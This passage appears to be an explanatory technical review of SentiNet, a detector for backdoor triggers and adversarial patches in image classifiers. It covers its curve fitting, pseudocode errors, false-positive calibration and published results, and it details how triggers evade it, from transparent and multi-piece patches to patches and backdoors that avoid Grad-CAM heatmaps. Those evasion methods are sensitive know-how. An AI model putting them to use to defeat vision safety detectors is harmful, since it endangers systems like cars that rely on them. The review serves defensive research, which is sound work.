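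### When the attacker has prepared the model for the inert patch

An attacker who trains the model can also influence how it responds to noise or checkerboards. Chou and colleagues describe such an attack on their own defence, in which the attacker trains the model to classify the inert patch as a target class. The inert patch then changes predictions just as the trigger does. They worry that the trigger would no longer stand out, because replacing its contents with the "inert" pattern would make no difference.

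With the algorithm as published, this attack would work less directly than that. A model that confidently assigns noise-covered images to the target class gets a high inert-patch confidence, which leaves the trigger in the upper right of the plane, where it is most suspicious. The attack would instead work by shifting the clean inputs. The confidence for the large harmless object in the table might rise from 0.35 to 0.95 while its fooled rate stayed at 60%. A defender who fitted the boundary to inputs like that would have to allow high fooled rates on the right-hand side, and a weaker trigger could then fall below the boundary.

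An attacker might do better to train the model to give low-confidence predictions whenever an image contains noise. All three inputs would then have an inert-patch confidence of perhaps 0.3, and the defender could rely only on the fooled rate. The small trigger, with a fooled rate of 96%, would be hard to distinguish from a harmless object big enough to fool the model on almost every test image.

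Chou and colleagues reply that the defender can still choose and check the inert patch after training, and that random noise makes the attack harder because the attacker does not know which pixels the defender will use. The first point is stronger, because an attacker could put different noise into each training image, and the network might then learn to respond to the grainy texture rather than to exact pixels. But a model that reacts to noise in general will also react to a small square of it in a corner, where it hides nothing, so the defender could detect this with a few hundred predictions on clean images. The defender can run the same check with a checkerboard and with plain grey, and drop any pattern that gives a very different result from the others at the same size and place.

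The problem does not arise with adversarial patches against an honestly trained model, because the attacker had no chance to train the model on the inert patch.

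## Setting the boundary between clean and suspicious inputs

SentiNet plots the pasting-test results for each candidate region as a point, with inert-patch confidence on the horizontal axis and the fooled rate on the vertical axis. It then needs a rule for which points are unusual enough to raise an alarm. Chou and colleagues reject the simplest rule, a fixed threshold for each measurement, because it is hard to know where to set the thresholds and which measurement should count for more.

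In SentiNet's plot of clean and attacked photographs for the face-recognition model, a parabola easily separated the two groups. A standard classifier could learn such a boundary from examples of both, but the defender has no attacked examples. A boundary learned from one attack might also fail on the next. If every trigger in the training examples fooled the model on more than 90% of the test images, the classifier might put the boundary at 75% and miss a weaker trigger that fools the model on 60%.

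SentiNet learns only where clean inputs normally lie, and flags inputs that lie too far above that area. An input at (0.30, 0.02) may be unusual, since its region hides a lot yet almost never produces the input's class, but this doesn't indicate an attack. A general outlier detector encloses the clean points on every side, so it could flag this input anyway.

### Fitting the curve

To get the clean points, SentiNet treats each clean test image like a new input, cuts out its candidate region and takes the two measurements. With one candidate region per image, a hundred images take about 20,000 predictions, but the defender only has to do this once, before SentiNet starts checking inputs. Pasting a region back onto its own image changes nothing and always counts as a success, so it makes sense to skip that pair.

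SentiNet then divides the horizontal axis into intervals and keeps the clean point with the highest fooled rate in each. It fits a curve f to these points by non-linear least squares, which means choosing the curve's parameters to minimise

Σ_j (y_j − f(x_j))²,

where x_j is the inert-patch confidence of the j-th kept point and y_j is its fooled rate.

The invented example below has ten clean points in five intervals.

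| Interval of confidence | Highest clean point | Other clean point | Curve at the highest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | (0.10, 0.94) | (0.15, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | (0.30, 0.68) | (0.36, 0.41) | 0.64 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | (0.50, 0.40) | (0.55, 0.21) | 0.40 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | (0.70, 0.20) | (0.78, 0.09) | 0.24 |
| 0.8 to 1 | (0.90, 0.18) | (0.94, 0.04) | 0.16 |

The best-fitting parabola through the five highest points is

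f(x) = (1 − x)² + 0.15.

It misses them by at most 0.04. A linear method can fit a parabola, because the formula is linear in its coefficients, but the non-linear method also allows other shapes, such as a decaying exponential.

The published description gives neither the number of intervals nor the formula for the curve, and both affect the result. An interval with forty clean points will usually have a higher maximum than one with three, so the curve tends to be too low where clean points are scarce. In the face-recognition experiment, only a few clean photographs had a low inert-patch confidence, so the curve there may cause large harmless objects to be flagged. One odd photograph, or an attacked image mistakenly included among the clean ones, can also raise the curve for a whole interval.

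### Measuring the distance

A new input below the curve passes. For an input at (a, b) above it, SentiNet finds the nearest point on the curve by minimising

√( (x − a)² + (f(x) − b)² )

over x. It does this with COBYLA (Constrained Optimization by Linear Approximation), a general-purpose optimizer that needs no derivatives. COBYLA evaluates the function at a few nearby points, fits a linear approximation to the values, takes a limited step downhill, and repeats with smaller steps as it closes in on a minimum.

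In the earlier invented table, the small trigger was at (0.92, 0.96). It is outside the curve, at a distance of 0.69 from the nearest point, which is about (0.39, 0.53). The large harmless object was at (0.35, 0.60). The curve's height there is 0.57, so the object is also outside, but only by a distance of 0.017.

SentiNet allows inputs to fall slightly outside the curve. It sets the tolerance to the mean distance from the curve of the clean points that lie outside it. In the example, these points are (0.30, 0.68) and (0.90, 0.18), at distances of 0.023 and 0.020. Their mean is 0.021, so SentiNet passes the large object and flags the trigger. It would also flag the clean point at 0.023, because some distances will always be above the mean unless they are all equal.

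COBYLA searches locally and can stop at the wrong minimum. If it started too far to the right in the trigger's case, it could settle on a point with an impossible confidence of 1.48, at a distance of 0.81. The trigger would still be far outside the tolerance, but a defender can avoid this error. Because there is only one variable, the defender can compute the distance at a thousand points between 0 and 1 and take the smallest.

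The distance also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. If it is computed from the raw count of fooled images instead of the fooled rate, a difference of one image weighs as much as the entire range of confidence from 0 to 1. The nearest point on a steep curve then has almost the same count as the input, so the distance measures little besides the gap in confidence. Dividing the count by the number of test images first puts both measurements on the same scale.

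### Where the text and the pseudocode disagree

The text of *SentiNet* bases the tolerance on clean points outside the curve, but the pseudocode sums the distances of points below the curve, where f(x) > y. It then divides the sum by the number of all clean points, including those it left out of the sum.

Take 100 clean points, of which 8 lie outside the curve at a mean distance of 0.05 and 92 lie below it at a mean distance of 0.20. The possible tolerances are:

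| Reading | Calculation | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the points outside, as the text suggests | 8 × 0.05 / 8 | 0.05 |
| Points outside, but divided by all points | 8 × 0.05 / 100 | 0.004 |
| Pseudocode exactly as printed | 92 × 0.20 / 100 | 0.184 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, SentiNet might flag about four of the eight outside points, or 4% of the clean images. With 0.004, it would flag nearly all eight. With 0.184, it would probably flag none, but it could also miss a weak trigger. The result for the large harmless object in the worked example also depends on the reading, because dividing by all ten clean points would cut the tolerance from 0.021 to 0.004 and cause a false alarm.

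The inequality appears to be a mistake. Swapped axes would not explain it, although the pseudocode writes a point's coordinates as (x, y) in one line and as (y, x) in another. Because the curve falls, the points below it are also the points to its left, so exchanging the axes would still select the wrong side. The workshop version of *SentiNet* does not settle the question because it mentions only a classifier trained on clean examples and leaves out the curve.

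The version in the paper's text makes the most sense. The pseudocode would raise the tolerance whenever the defender added clean images from far below the curve, even though those images can't be used to measure how far clean inputs fall above it. Dividing by all points would instead shrink the tolerance towards zero as the defender added ordinary images. Anyone who reports results for SentiNet should state which version they used.

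### Fixing the false positive rate in advance

On any of these readings, the defender has to measure the false positive rate afterwards instead of choosing it. In the SentiNet paper's tests, it ranged from 0.3% to 13.1%. The defender could instead pick an acceptable rate and set the tolerance to match, as *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) did when it ran SentiNet at a 5% false positive rate.

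*A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for setting the boundary that works with any detector that produces a single score. For SentiNet, the score could be the distance from the curve, negative for points below it. The defender scores a set of clean inputs and looks for a threshold that few of them exceed. With 1,000 clean inputs and a target of 5%, the obvious choice is the score that 50 of them exceed.

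But another 1,000 clean inputs would give a slightly different threshold, and the true false positive rate might turn out to be 6%. Xian and colleagues therefore leave a margin of

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the accepted risk that the true rate is above the target. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 inputs, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. Subtracting it from the 5% target leaves 1.1%, so only 11 of the 1,000 clean scores may exceed the threshold.

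With 100 inputs, the margin is 12.2 points, which is larger than the target, so the procedure uses the highest clean score as the threshold and the guarantee no longer applies. Under this formula, guaranteeing a 5% target takes about 600 clean inputs, and guaranteeing 1% takes about 15,000. The 100 images that are enough for SentiNet's pasting test are far too few for this calibration.

The guarantee also requires the calibration inputs and future clean inputs to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Six hundred consecutive frames from one drive do not qualify, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The defender should also fit the curve to one set of clean images and set the threshold with another. A curve drawn through the highest points of a set lies closer to those points than to new ones, so using the same set for both would underestimate how far new clean inputs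 fall from the curve.

Xian and colleagues tested their procedure against ten attacks in experiments on road signs, using a different score calculated from the network's internal representation of the image. The false positive rates agreed with the theoretical limits. A defender can't get a comparable guarantee for the true positive rate without assuming something about the attack, because an unknown trigger could produce any score.

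SentiNet's own rule needs a looser assumption, that future clean inputs will seldom fall further above the curve than the average outlier in the sample. This assumption may still hold after some changes in the mix of images. For instance, if the camera captures more close-ups, the points should mostly move along the curve, towards lower confidence and higher fooled rates, rather than across it. But snow on the signs or a new camera could change the model's confidence in ways the old curve does not describe. A guaranteed rate would also stop holding in those conditions, so with either rule the defender should keep measuring clean inputs after deployment.

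The false-alarm rate can also differ greatly between classes. If one type of sign makes up a tenth of the clean inputs and accounts for all the false alarms, an overall rate of 5% means that SentiNet flags half of the clean images of that sign.

### What a false positive rate means in use

Let p be the share of inputs that carry an attack, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

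pT / ( pT + (1 − p) F ).

If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger and SentiNet catches 99% of these attacks, it flags 99 of the 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so about 2% of the flagged inputs are attacks. At a rate of 0.3%, it flags about 300 clean inputs, and about 25% of the flagged inputs are attacks. Catching all 100 attacks would barely change either percentage.

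For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, roughly the share of inputs that are attacked. If only one input in a million were attacked, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.3% would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every real one.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits it and finds that most machine-learning detectors in that field still have false positive rates of around one in a hundred, while a few reach one in a thousand. By that standard 0.3% is a good result, but it comes from a single false alarm among 400 clean faces. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate therefore extends to about 1.4%, at which only about 7% of the alarms would be real.

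*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision (the share of alarms that are real) along with the share of attacks caught. It also warns that precision is misleading when the test data contain too many attacks. On a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector with a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 95%, compared with 2% in the example above. Most of SentiNet's tests had this balance, so a defender can use their error rates for planning only after putting in a realistic value for p.

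### What to do with a flagged input

The simplest response is to reject the image and give no label, which stops the attacker from choosing the class. But if a car treats a rejected stop sign as if there were no sign, the attacker has still succeeded. Rejection is safe only if the system has a cautious fallback, such as slowing down, and even then anyone with a detectable sticker can make cars slow down.

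A video camera captures the same object in many frames. Chou and colleagues suggest combining the predictions from about ten frames by majority vote. In their test with a banana and a printed patch, this gave the correct class throughout the clean video and rejected the attacked one. If each frame had a 10% false positive rate and errors were independent, six or more false alarms would occur in about one of every 7,000 groups of ten frames. Real errors are correlated, because whatever causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Voting will help less than this calculation suggests, especially when the car is standing still.

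The defender could also cover the suspicious region with the inert patch and run the classifier again. This requires one more prediction and may recover the correct label. It should work best for a sticker beside an object, since covering the sticker leaves the object visible. A flower on a stop sign is a harder case, because a coarse mask may also hide much of the lettering. If the mask misses part of the trigger, the classifier may still predict the attacker's class.

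Relabelling also does harm when the alarm is false. SentiNet's candidate region contains the strongest evidence for the model's label, so covering it in a clean photograph of a dog hides the dog. Suppose covering the region makes the label wrong in 30% of false alarms. At a false positive rate of 5%, the 4,995 false alarms in the earlier example would produce about 1,500 new errors, while relabelling could correct at most 99 attacks. These counts ignore severity, and one misread stop sign may matter more than many misread photographs of dogs. On a road, the new errors would also include misread stop signs.

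The defender can limit the damage by accepting the second label only when the model is confident in it, and rejecting the image otherwise. A confident label can still be wrong, since an inert patch can itself push some models towards an unrelated class. Keeping the regions from flagged images also helps to identify triggers. False alarms should come from many different objects, so a small pattern that keeps appearing with the same predicted class is probably a trigger. The defender can confirm this by pasting the pattern onto new clean images.

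## What the authors' own tests found

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three models, each attacked in a different way: a face-recognition model with altered weights, a road-sign model with poisoned training data, and a normally trained ImageNet classifier shown adversarial patches. They also filmed a printed patch next to a banana. SentiNet caught nearly every attack on the face and ImageNet models. On the road-sign model, it missed about one attack in seven and raised far more false alarms.

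### Results on still images

The face-recognition model was a VGG-16 network, and its trigger was the small square in the corner of the photograph. SentiNet flagged 365 of the 368 photographs on which this attack worked.

The road-sign model was a Faster R-CNN, a network that finds the objects in a picture and labels each one. Its trigger was the flower sticker. SentiNet caught 114 of 134 attacked signs and flagged 19 of 145 clean ones.

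Chou and colleagues tested the third attack on an ordinary VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, using patches of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced. SentiNet detected 333 of 338 images with one patch and 368 of 369 with two.

| Test | Model | Attacks caught | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights, faces | VGG-16 | 365 of 368 | 99.2% | 99.8% with noise, 99.5% with a checkerboard |
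| Poisoned data, road signs | Faster R-CNN | 114 of 134 | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| One adversarial patch | VGG-16 | 333 of 338 | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Two adversarial patches | VGG-16 | 368 of 369 | 99.7% | 95.3% |

*SentiNet* contains two errors that can mislead a reader. Its results table gives 99.2% for the test with two patches, but 368 of 369 is 99.7%. The text also calls the 19 flagged clean signs false negatives (missed attacks), but they are false positives. This error is easy to overlook because SentiNet missed a similar number of attacked signs, 20. A reader who takes the text literally will miss the paper's highest false positive rate, 13.1%.

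The road-sign test was also the smallest, so its rates are the least certain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 78% to 90% for the true positive rate and about 9% to 20% for the false positive rate. Even the favourable ends of these intervals are clearly worse than the results on faces. Chou and colleagues blame a coarse heatmap, but the number of classes may also have contributed. The road-sign detector that Gu and colleagues built has only three classes, which raises the fooled rates of clean signs.

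False alarms were also more common on ImageNet photographs (about one in 21) than on faces (one in 400 with noise). Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021), in *Jujutsu*, found the same pattern with their own detector, which also pastes suspicious regions onto other images. It raised no false alarms on celebrity faces but flagged about 4% of clean ImageNet photographs. They point out that the region cut from an object photograph may contain the whole object, such as a small bird, which the model will still recognize after pasting. The region cut from a portrait usually contains only part of a face. This would explain why SentiNet's best result came from faces, and it suggests that anyone defending an object classifier should expect a false-alarm rate closer to the ImageNet figure.

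SentiNet missed five attacks with one patch and one attack with two patches, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two patches for the same class also shouldn't be harder to detect than one. Both raise the score of that class, so the heatmap should cover both, and if the mask includes only one, that one can still change the prediction on other images. The test was still worth doing because most patch defences assume a single patch, as Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) point out in *SpaNN*.

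### Why only successful attacks count

Chou and colleagues calculate the true positive rate using only attacked images that fooled the model. They exclude a patched photograph of a dog, for example, if the model still labels it "dog".

This is reasonable for a detector meant to stop an attacker from controlling the label. When the patch fails, the label is still right and there is nothing to prevent. SentiNet also looks for the evidence behind the predicted class, so on that photograph the heatmap should highlight the dog, and the pasting test would examine part of the dog. Counting this as a missed attack would lower the true positive rate without showing a weakness an attacker could use.

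The drawback is that the true positive rate does not reveal how often the attack worked in the first place. If an attack fools the model on a share s of images and the detector catches a share T of those successes, the share of all attempts that get through is

s (1 − T).

*Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (2021), which proposes a rival detector called TaintRadar, reports how often two patches fooled an ImageNet VGG-16 and how often SentiNet caught them. A patch made from 16 images and placed in the bottom right corner fooled the model on 384 of 400 photographs, and SentiNet caught all 384. A smaller patch made from a single image fooled the model on 151, but SentiNet caught 76 of these, so 75 of the 400 attempts (about 19%) got through. The smaller patch was therefore the better attack against SentiNet, despite being much weaker against the undefended model. A defender could not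 work out its 19% success rate from SentiNet's 50% true positive rate alone. The smaller patch is hardly a universal attack, however, so it falls outside what SentiNet claims to detect.

### Recomputing the averages

Chou and colleagues average the rates from their individual tests and get 96.22% for true positives and 95.36% for true negatives. The workshop version gives the same averages but omits the individual results, so anyone who reads only that version won't see that the road-sign rates were about ten points lower.

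The averages come from five rows. Two are for the face model, one with each inert patch, and the others are for the road signs, the single patch and the two patches. Changing the inert patch does not create a new attack, so the averages count the face model, which has the best results, twice. Correcting the 99.2% figure for two patches would raise the first average slightly, to 96.3%.

With one row per attack type (the face model with noise, the road signs and the single patch), the average share of attacks caught falls to 94.3% and the average share of clean images accepted falls to 94.0%. This raises the rate of missed attacks by about half, from 3.8% to 5.7%, and the rate of false alarms by about 30%, from 4.6% to 6.0%. The published averages also leave out the video, and adding it as a fourth row gives 94.1% and 93.0%.

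SentiNet caught 812 of the 840 attacked images in the three main tests, or 96.7%. This pooled rate is higher than the average of the three tests' rates because the road-sign test had the fewest images. None of these figures predicts how well SentiNet would work on a particular system. For a defender with a camera on a car, the road-sign result is more useful than any average, but it covers only one model and one sticker.

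### The printed patch on video

A printed patch's apparent size, angle and lighting change as the camera moves, while a digital patch reaches the classifier with exactly the pixels the attacker chose. Chou and colleagues therefore filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it and ran SentiNet on each frame. It flagged 93.7% of 541 attacked frames and passed 90.2% of 610 clean ones, which means it missed about 34 attacks and raised about 60 false alarms.

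Both rates are lower than for digital patches, and the false positive rate roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 9.8%. Taking a majority vote over about ten frames removed the errors in both videos. If the groups of frames did not overlap, the vote made about 54 correct decisions on the attacked video and 61 on the clean one, though all involved the same banana and the same patch. Voting also takes more computation, since SentiNet has to analyse about ten frames for each decision.

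Other researchers have repeated the experiment with their own detectors. *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* describes five videos of a banana with a printed patch and five without, with the objects in different positions. Its detector, TaintRadar, caught 88.6% of the 598 frames in which the patch worked and raised one false alarm on 600 clean frames. Chen and colleagues put a printed patch next to a mobile phone, and it fooled their classifier in 80% of the frames. Their detector caught 95.9% of those attacks, with false positive rates between 3.0% and 5.5% at the settings that caught the most attacks.

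Each team filmed its own scene, so these figures can't be used to rank the detectors, but they suggest that a false positive rate near 10% is avoidable when filming a banana on a table. SentiNet's 60 false alarms may be due to the method, or to one video in which the banana filled a large part of the frame.

### Running time

*SentiNet* reports a running time of about 2.5 seconds per image on a K80, a data-centre GPU from 2014. This total is based on both measured times and an assumption.

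| Step | Time in the total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Segmenting the image | 2.0 s | measured, not on the GPU |
| Computing the heatmaps | 0.4 s | measured |
| Forward pass through the classifier | 0.1 s | assumed (measured time: 2.5 s) |

With the measured forward pass, the total is 4.9 seconds, almost twice the published figure. The assumption is plausible because the predictions on different test images are independent. Spreading them over 25 such GPUs would at best cut 2.5 seconds to 0.1, and a single current data-centre GPU could probably come close. But faster GPUs would not shorten the two seconds of segmentation, which does not run on them. Even if the forward pass took no time, SentiNet would still need 2.4 seconds per image.

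Later papers give different running times for SentiNet. *Februus* (2019), which proposes a method for removing triggers from images, gives 23.3 seconds, the total in the 2018 version of *SentiNet* for running the steps one after another. *Februus* takes about 0.03 seconds on a VGG-16 and reports a speedup of roughly 800 times, but against the measured 4.9 seconds the factor would be about 160. The measurement in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* is more informative because it comes from a reimplementation. SentiNet took 7.73 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti, a newer GPU than the K80, while TaintRadar took 0.079 seconds on the same machine. A defender who builds SentiNet in the obvious way therefore can't count on 2.5 seconds.

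All of these times are too long for a car that has to react to each sign. *Februus* cites about 0.1 seconds as an acceptable delay for self-driving systems. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds and 68 metres in 4.9. Checking ten frames one after another for a majority vote would take 25 seconds even at the published speed.

The delay matters less when nobody needs an immediate answer, for example when a website screens uploaded photographs. Some newer defences are no faster. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) timed two of them at 1.58 and 7.98 seconds per image. Its own method, which uses a large vision-language model to examine suspicious regions, took about two seconds. These times were measured on different hardware, so the comparison is only rough.

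### What the tests can show about current models

VGG-16 dates from 2014 and Faster R-CNN from 2015, and the authors' tests against attackers who know about SentiNet also used VGG-16. The results show that the pasting test can separate strong universal patches from ordinary objects on networks of that generation. A second team reproduced the adversarial-patch test in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* and got a true positive rate of 98.11% at a false positive rate of about 4%, almost the same as the original result.

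SentiNet did worse on a different convolutional network. Chen and colleagues ran it on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and patches that covered 5% to 7% of the image. It caught 73.04% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 7.66%. The patches fooled the undefended model on 94% to nearly 100% of images, so weak patches can't explain the drop.

Chen and colleagues attribute the missed attacks to the mask-trimming step, which can cut the patch out of the candidate region. But the published SentiNet algorithm also tests the untrimmed mask, so either their version tested only the trimmed masks or the misses have another cause.

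One possible cause is the position of the patch. Chen and colleagues placed theirs at random, so some covered the middle of the picture, where an inert patch lowers the model's confidence more and an attack is harder to tell from a large harmless object. *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* reports a result that supports this explanation. SentiNet always caught one patch when it was in the bottom right corner, but caught it about 89% of the time at random positions. Another possible cause is that ResNet-50 produces a coarser heatmap. On a standard 224 by 224 image, its last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid, while VGG-16's has a 14 by 14 grid. Both may contribute, and testing SentiNet on both networks with the same patches in the same places would show how much each does.

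The 2020 tests give no detection rate for vision transformers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made for convolutional object detectors can also fool transformer classifiers. Whether SentiNet would catch such patches depends largely on its heatmaps, which it generates with Grad-CAM, a method that is much less dependable on transformers.

The tests also cover few kinds of trigger: a square, a flower and patches made by one method. This limitation is still common, as *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) notes that little work has tested patch detection on a wide variety of patches. Test sets have grown, though. Byrd Victorica and colleagues made versions of 3,334 ImageNet photographs with one, two and four patches just to study how a ResNet-50 responds. Their detector's lowest accuracy was 96.64% on image classification and 86.13% on object detection. SentiNet's weakest result also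 came from an object detector, so a good result on classifying whole photographs may not hold for a system that finds and labels several objects in a scene.

A defender who wants to know how SentiNet performs on a current model has to repeat the test on that model. If SentiNet detects all of about 300 independent successful attacks, the defender can be 95% confident that its true positive rate for that kind of attack is above 99%. If it misses one, the defender would need about 470 attacks to reach the same conclusion. The patches should vary in design and position, because 300 copies of one sticker in one corner would only show that SentiNet detects that sticker there.

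## When a trigger escapes the test

SentiNet works best on triggers that are small and in one piece, that the heatmap highlights, and that force their class on almost any image. A trigger that lacks one of these properties scores lower on at least one of the two measurements, which moves its point away from the upper right of the plane and towards the clean inputs.

The examples below are invented. They reuse the curve f(x) = (1 − x)² + 0.15 from the earlier example, and an input passes if its fooled rate is below the curve.

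| Trigger | Inert-patch confidence | Fooled rate | Height of the curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has all four properties | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.16 | flagged |
| In several pieces, with only one in the mask | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.15 | passes |
| Very large | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.92 | passes |
| Missed by the heatmap | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.17 | passes |
| Works on one class only | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.16 | passes |

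The very large trigger goes undetected and lies on the left of the plane, among large harmless objects. The other undetected triggers lie at the bottom right, among small harmless objects.

### Triggers in several pieces

If a trigger consists of separate pieces that only work together, the mask may miss some of them. Pasting an incomplete trigger changes few predictions, so the fooled rate falls. If the mask covers all the pieces and the space between them, the region may be large enough to lower the inert-patch confidence instead.

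Chou and colleagues say that separated patches could be a problem for SentiNet and suggest that a finer heatmap method might help. In their test with two toaster patches, the masks covered substantial parts of both patches 97.4% of the time, which shows that Grad-CAM can highlight two places at once. But each patch was a complete trigger with a strong effect on the network. The pieces of a divided trigger might each have a weak effect, so the test doesn't show whether SentiNet would detect that kind of trigger.

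In the extreme case, the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. No small region contains it, so SentiNet has nothing suitable to cut out. Later benchmarks include such triggers.

### Large triggers

Chou and colleagues tested adversarial patches of several sizes and confirmed that the inert-patch confidence falls as the trigger grows. But SentiNet can still detect strong patches that are fairly large. In their main ImageNet test, the patches covered about a quarter of the image, and SentiNet caught nearly all the successful attacks.

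The invented curve shows why a strong patch can be fairly large and still be detected. A patch that fools the model on 96% of the test images stays above the curve until the inert-patch confidence drops to 0.10, while one that fools it on 80% goes below the curve at 0.19. A large patch therefore has a better chance of passing if it is somewhat weaker.

Chou and colleagues found that partly transparent patches can escape SentiNet. The region SentiNet cuts out then contains a fainter patch mixed with the original picture, which can lower the fooled rate. The inert patch still covers the whole region, so the confidence stays as low as it was for a solid patch. Above a size ratio of 0.35, the attacked inputs dropped below the decision boundary while the attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

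*SentiNet* does not make clear whether this ratio refers to area or width. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a square patch with 35% of the area would be about 133 pixels wide, while one with 35% of the width would be about 78 pixels wide and cover 12% of the area. Area fits better with the main test, where SentiNet had little trouble with solid patches covering 25% of the image, but the transparency makes the comparison uncertain.

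Chou and colleagues reply that an object this large may not count as an attack. They cite Brown and colleagues, who observed that a photograph of a real toaster also changes the label to "toaster" if it is large enough. When a big toaster is in front of a banana, the label "toaster" is not much of a mistake. SentiNet is designed to catch objects that have far more influence than their size would justify, which doesn't describe a very large object.

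The reply is reasonable for real toasters, but less so for a partly transparent patch. If a person can still read the stop sign underneath but the model can't, the car is in as much danger as it would be with a small sticker. A large patch is also easier to place than the ratio suggests. In the road-sign test, Chou and colleagues cropped each photograph to the sign, so a sticker that looks modest from the street can take up a large share of the image.

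A defender can't solve the problem by flagging everything on the left of the plane, because that would reject ordinary close-ups too.

### Triggers that the heatmap misses

If the mask misses the trigger, SentiNet pastes a harmless part of the picture onto the test images. The fooled rate is then that of a harmless object, and the inert-patch confidence depends on the size of the region the mask covers. The point plotted from these two values can fall anywhere among the points for clean inputs, so a better boundary would not separate it from them.

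Chou and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knew how SentiNet works could manipulate the heatmap. By changing pixels all over an image, they could make Grad-CAM produce almost any heatmap. Their threat model rules this out, since the attacker controls only the patch. When they confined the changes to a small region, the heatmap changed only near that region, so they couldn't make it highlight the opposite corner of the image instead. They could weaken the heatmap over the patch, but the patch then caused fewer misclassifications.

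They next built patches designed from the start both to fool the model and to stay out of the heatmap. They varied the weight on each aim and made 40 patches for every setting. They put each patch on 100 ImageNet photographs, which gave 4,000 images per setting. They counted a patch as hidden if its overlap with the heatmap region was below 0.5.

Patches that fooled the model more often were hidden from Grad-CAM less often. At the best setting, about 10% of the images met both criteria. Chou and colleagues conclude that the two aims conflict because Grad-CAM picks up some of what makes the patch effective.

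The 10% figure could overestimate or underestimate the danger. A region that contains 40% of a patch may still change many predictions, so SentiNet might catch some of the patches that counted as hidden. But the figure is an average over 40 patches, and an attacker would use only the best one. A better patch may also exist even if a search fails to find it.

Other research does not uphold the conclusion that fooling the model and avoiding the heatmap are conflicting aims.

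*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) describes patches that cover about 8% of the image. On a VGG-19 network, ordinary patches contained 76% of the heatmap's total intensity. Patches designed to mislead the heatmap contained 7%, slightly less than their share of the area, and still made the network predict the attacker's class on 78% of 50,000 photographs. On two other convolutional networks, the success rates were 90% and 94%.

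Subramanya and colleagues fitted each of those patches to a single photograph, so the patches were not universal, and the pasting test might miss them even with a perfect mask. But they also made a universal patch for each of 20 classes, against a network that other researchers had trained to give more accurate heatmaps. Nineteen of the 20 patches made the network predict their class on more than 84% of the test images, and none accounted for more than 4% of the heatmap's intensity.

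They did not run SentiNet, and parts of a faint response could still pass its 15% cut-off. Even so, their results are far from the 10% that Chou and colleagues achieved. One likely reason is that they kept most of their patches in a fixed corner. Chou and colleagues followed the method of Brown and colleagues, whose patches must work at many positions, sizes and angles, which leaves less freedom to meet a further aim.

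An attacker who trains the model has even more freedom. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained backdoored models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to produce nearly the same heatmap with the trigger as without it. When they put the trigger on a photograph of a dog, the model's prediction changed to "automobile", but the heatmap still highlighted the dog's head.

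They then tested SentiNet on these models. At its usual 15% cut-off, the overlap between the mask and the trigger was 0.65 for an ordinary backdoor and almost nothing for the hidden one. They trained a standard classifier on the two measurements to see whether these still distinguished attacked inputs from clean ones. The classifier was right at least 97% of the time for the ordinary backdoor, but at most 66.4% of the time for the hidden one, where guessing would give 50%. This test favors SentiNet because the classifier learned from examples of the attack, which a real defender would not have.

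With the trigger hidden, the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, and the trigger still worked almost every time. The conflict that Chou and colleagues observed therefore seems to arise only when the attacker has to work with somebody else's model.

*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* describes another failure. A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels added to every input so that a trained model can perform a new task. Grad-CAM's heatmaps concentrated on the trigger when it had a fixed pattern. When the attacker instead optimised the pixels of a 4-by-4 trigger, SentiNet missed between 37% and 99.7% of the attacks in four tests, with false positive rates of 6.5% to 12.2%. The paper attributes the misses to Grad-CAM failing to locate the trigger.

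A second heatmap method may help against patches designed to avoid Grad-CAM. Subramanya and colleagues also made heatmaps with a slower method, which covers one part of the image at a time. The patches still accounted for 32% of the intensity in these heatmaps, about four times their share of the area, compared with 80% for ordinary patches. A defender who takes candidate regions from both methods might therefore still find the patch, though this would require many extra predictions. An attacker who expected both methods could try to avoid both.

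### Attacks on the other steps

Chou and colleagues also considered attacks on the step where SentiNet finds other classes in the picture and uses them to trim the mask. An attacker might design part of the patch to resemble another class, so that SentiNet trims that part away. Chou and colleagues think such a patch would be very hard to make, because it would need two regions that depend on each other and still work on any image. The attacker would also gain little, since SentiNet tests the untrimmed mask as well.

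An attacker might instead try to make the segmentation algorithm produce many small fragments outside the patch. The model would classify these with low confidence, SentiNet would fail to find the true class, and the mask would keep too much of the picture. The larger region would lower the inert-patch confidence and move the point to the left. After inspecting the algorithm, Chou and colleagues judged that an attacker who controls only a small part of the image probably couldn't do this.

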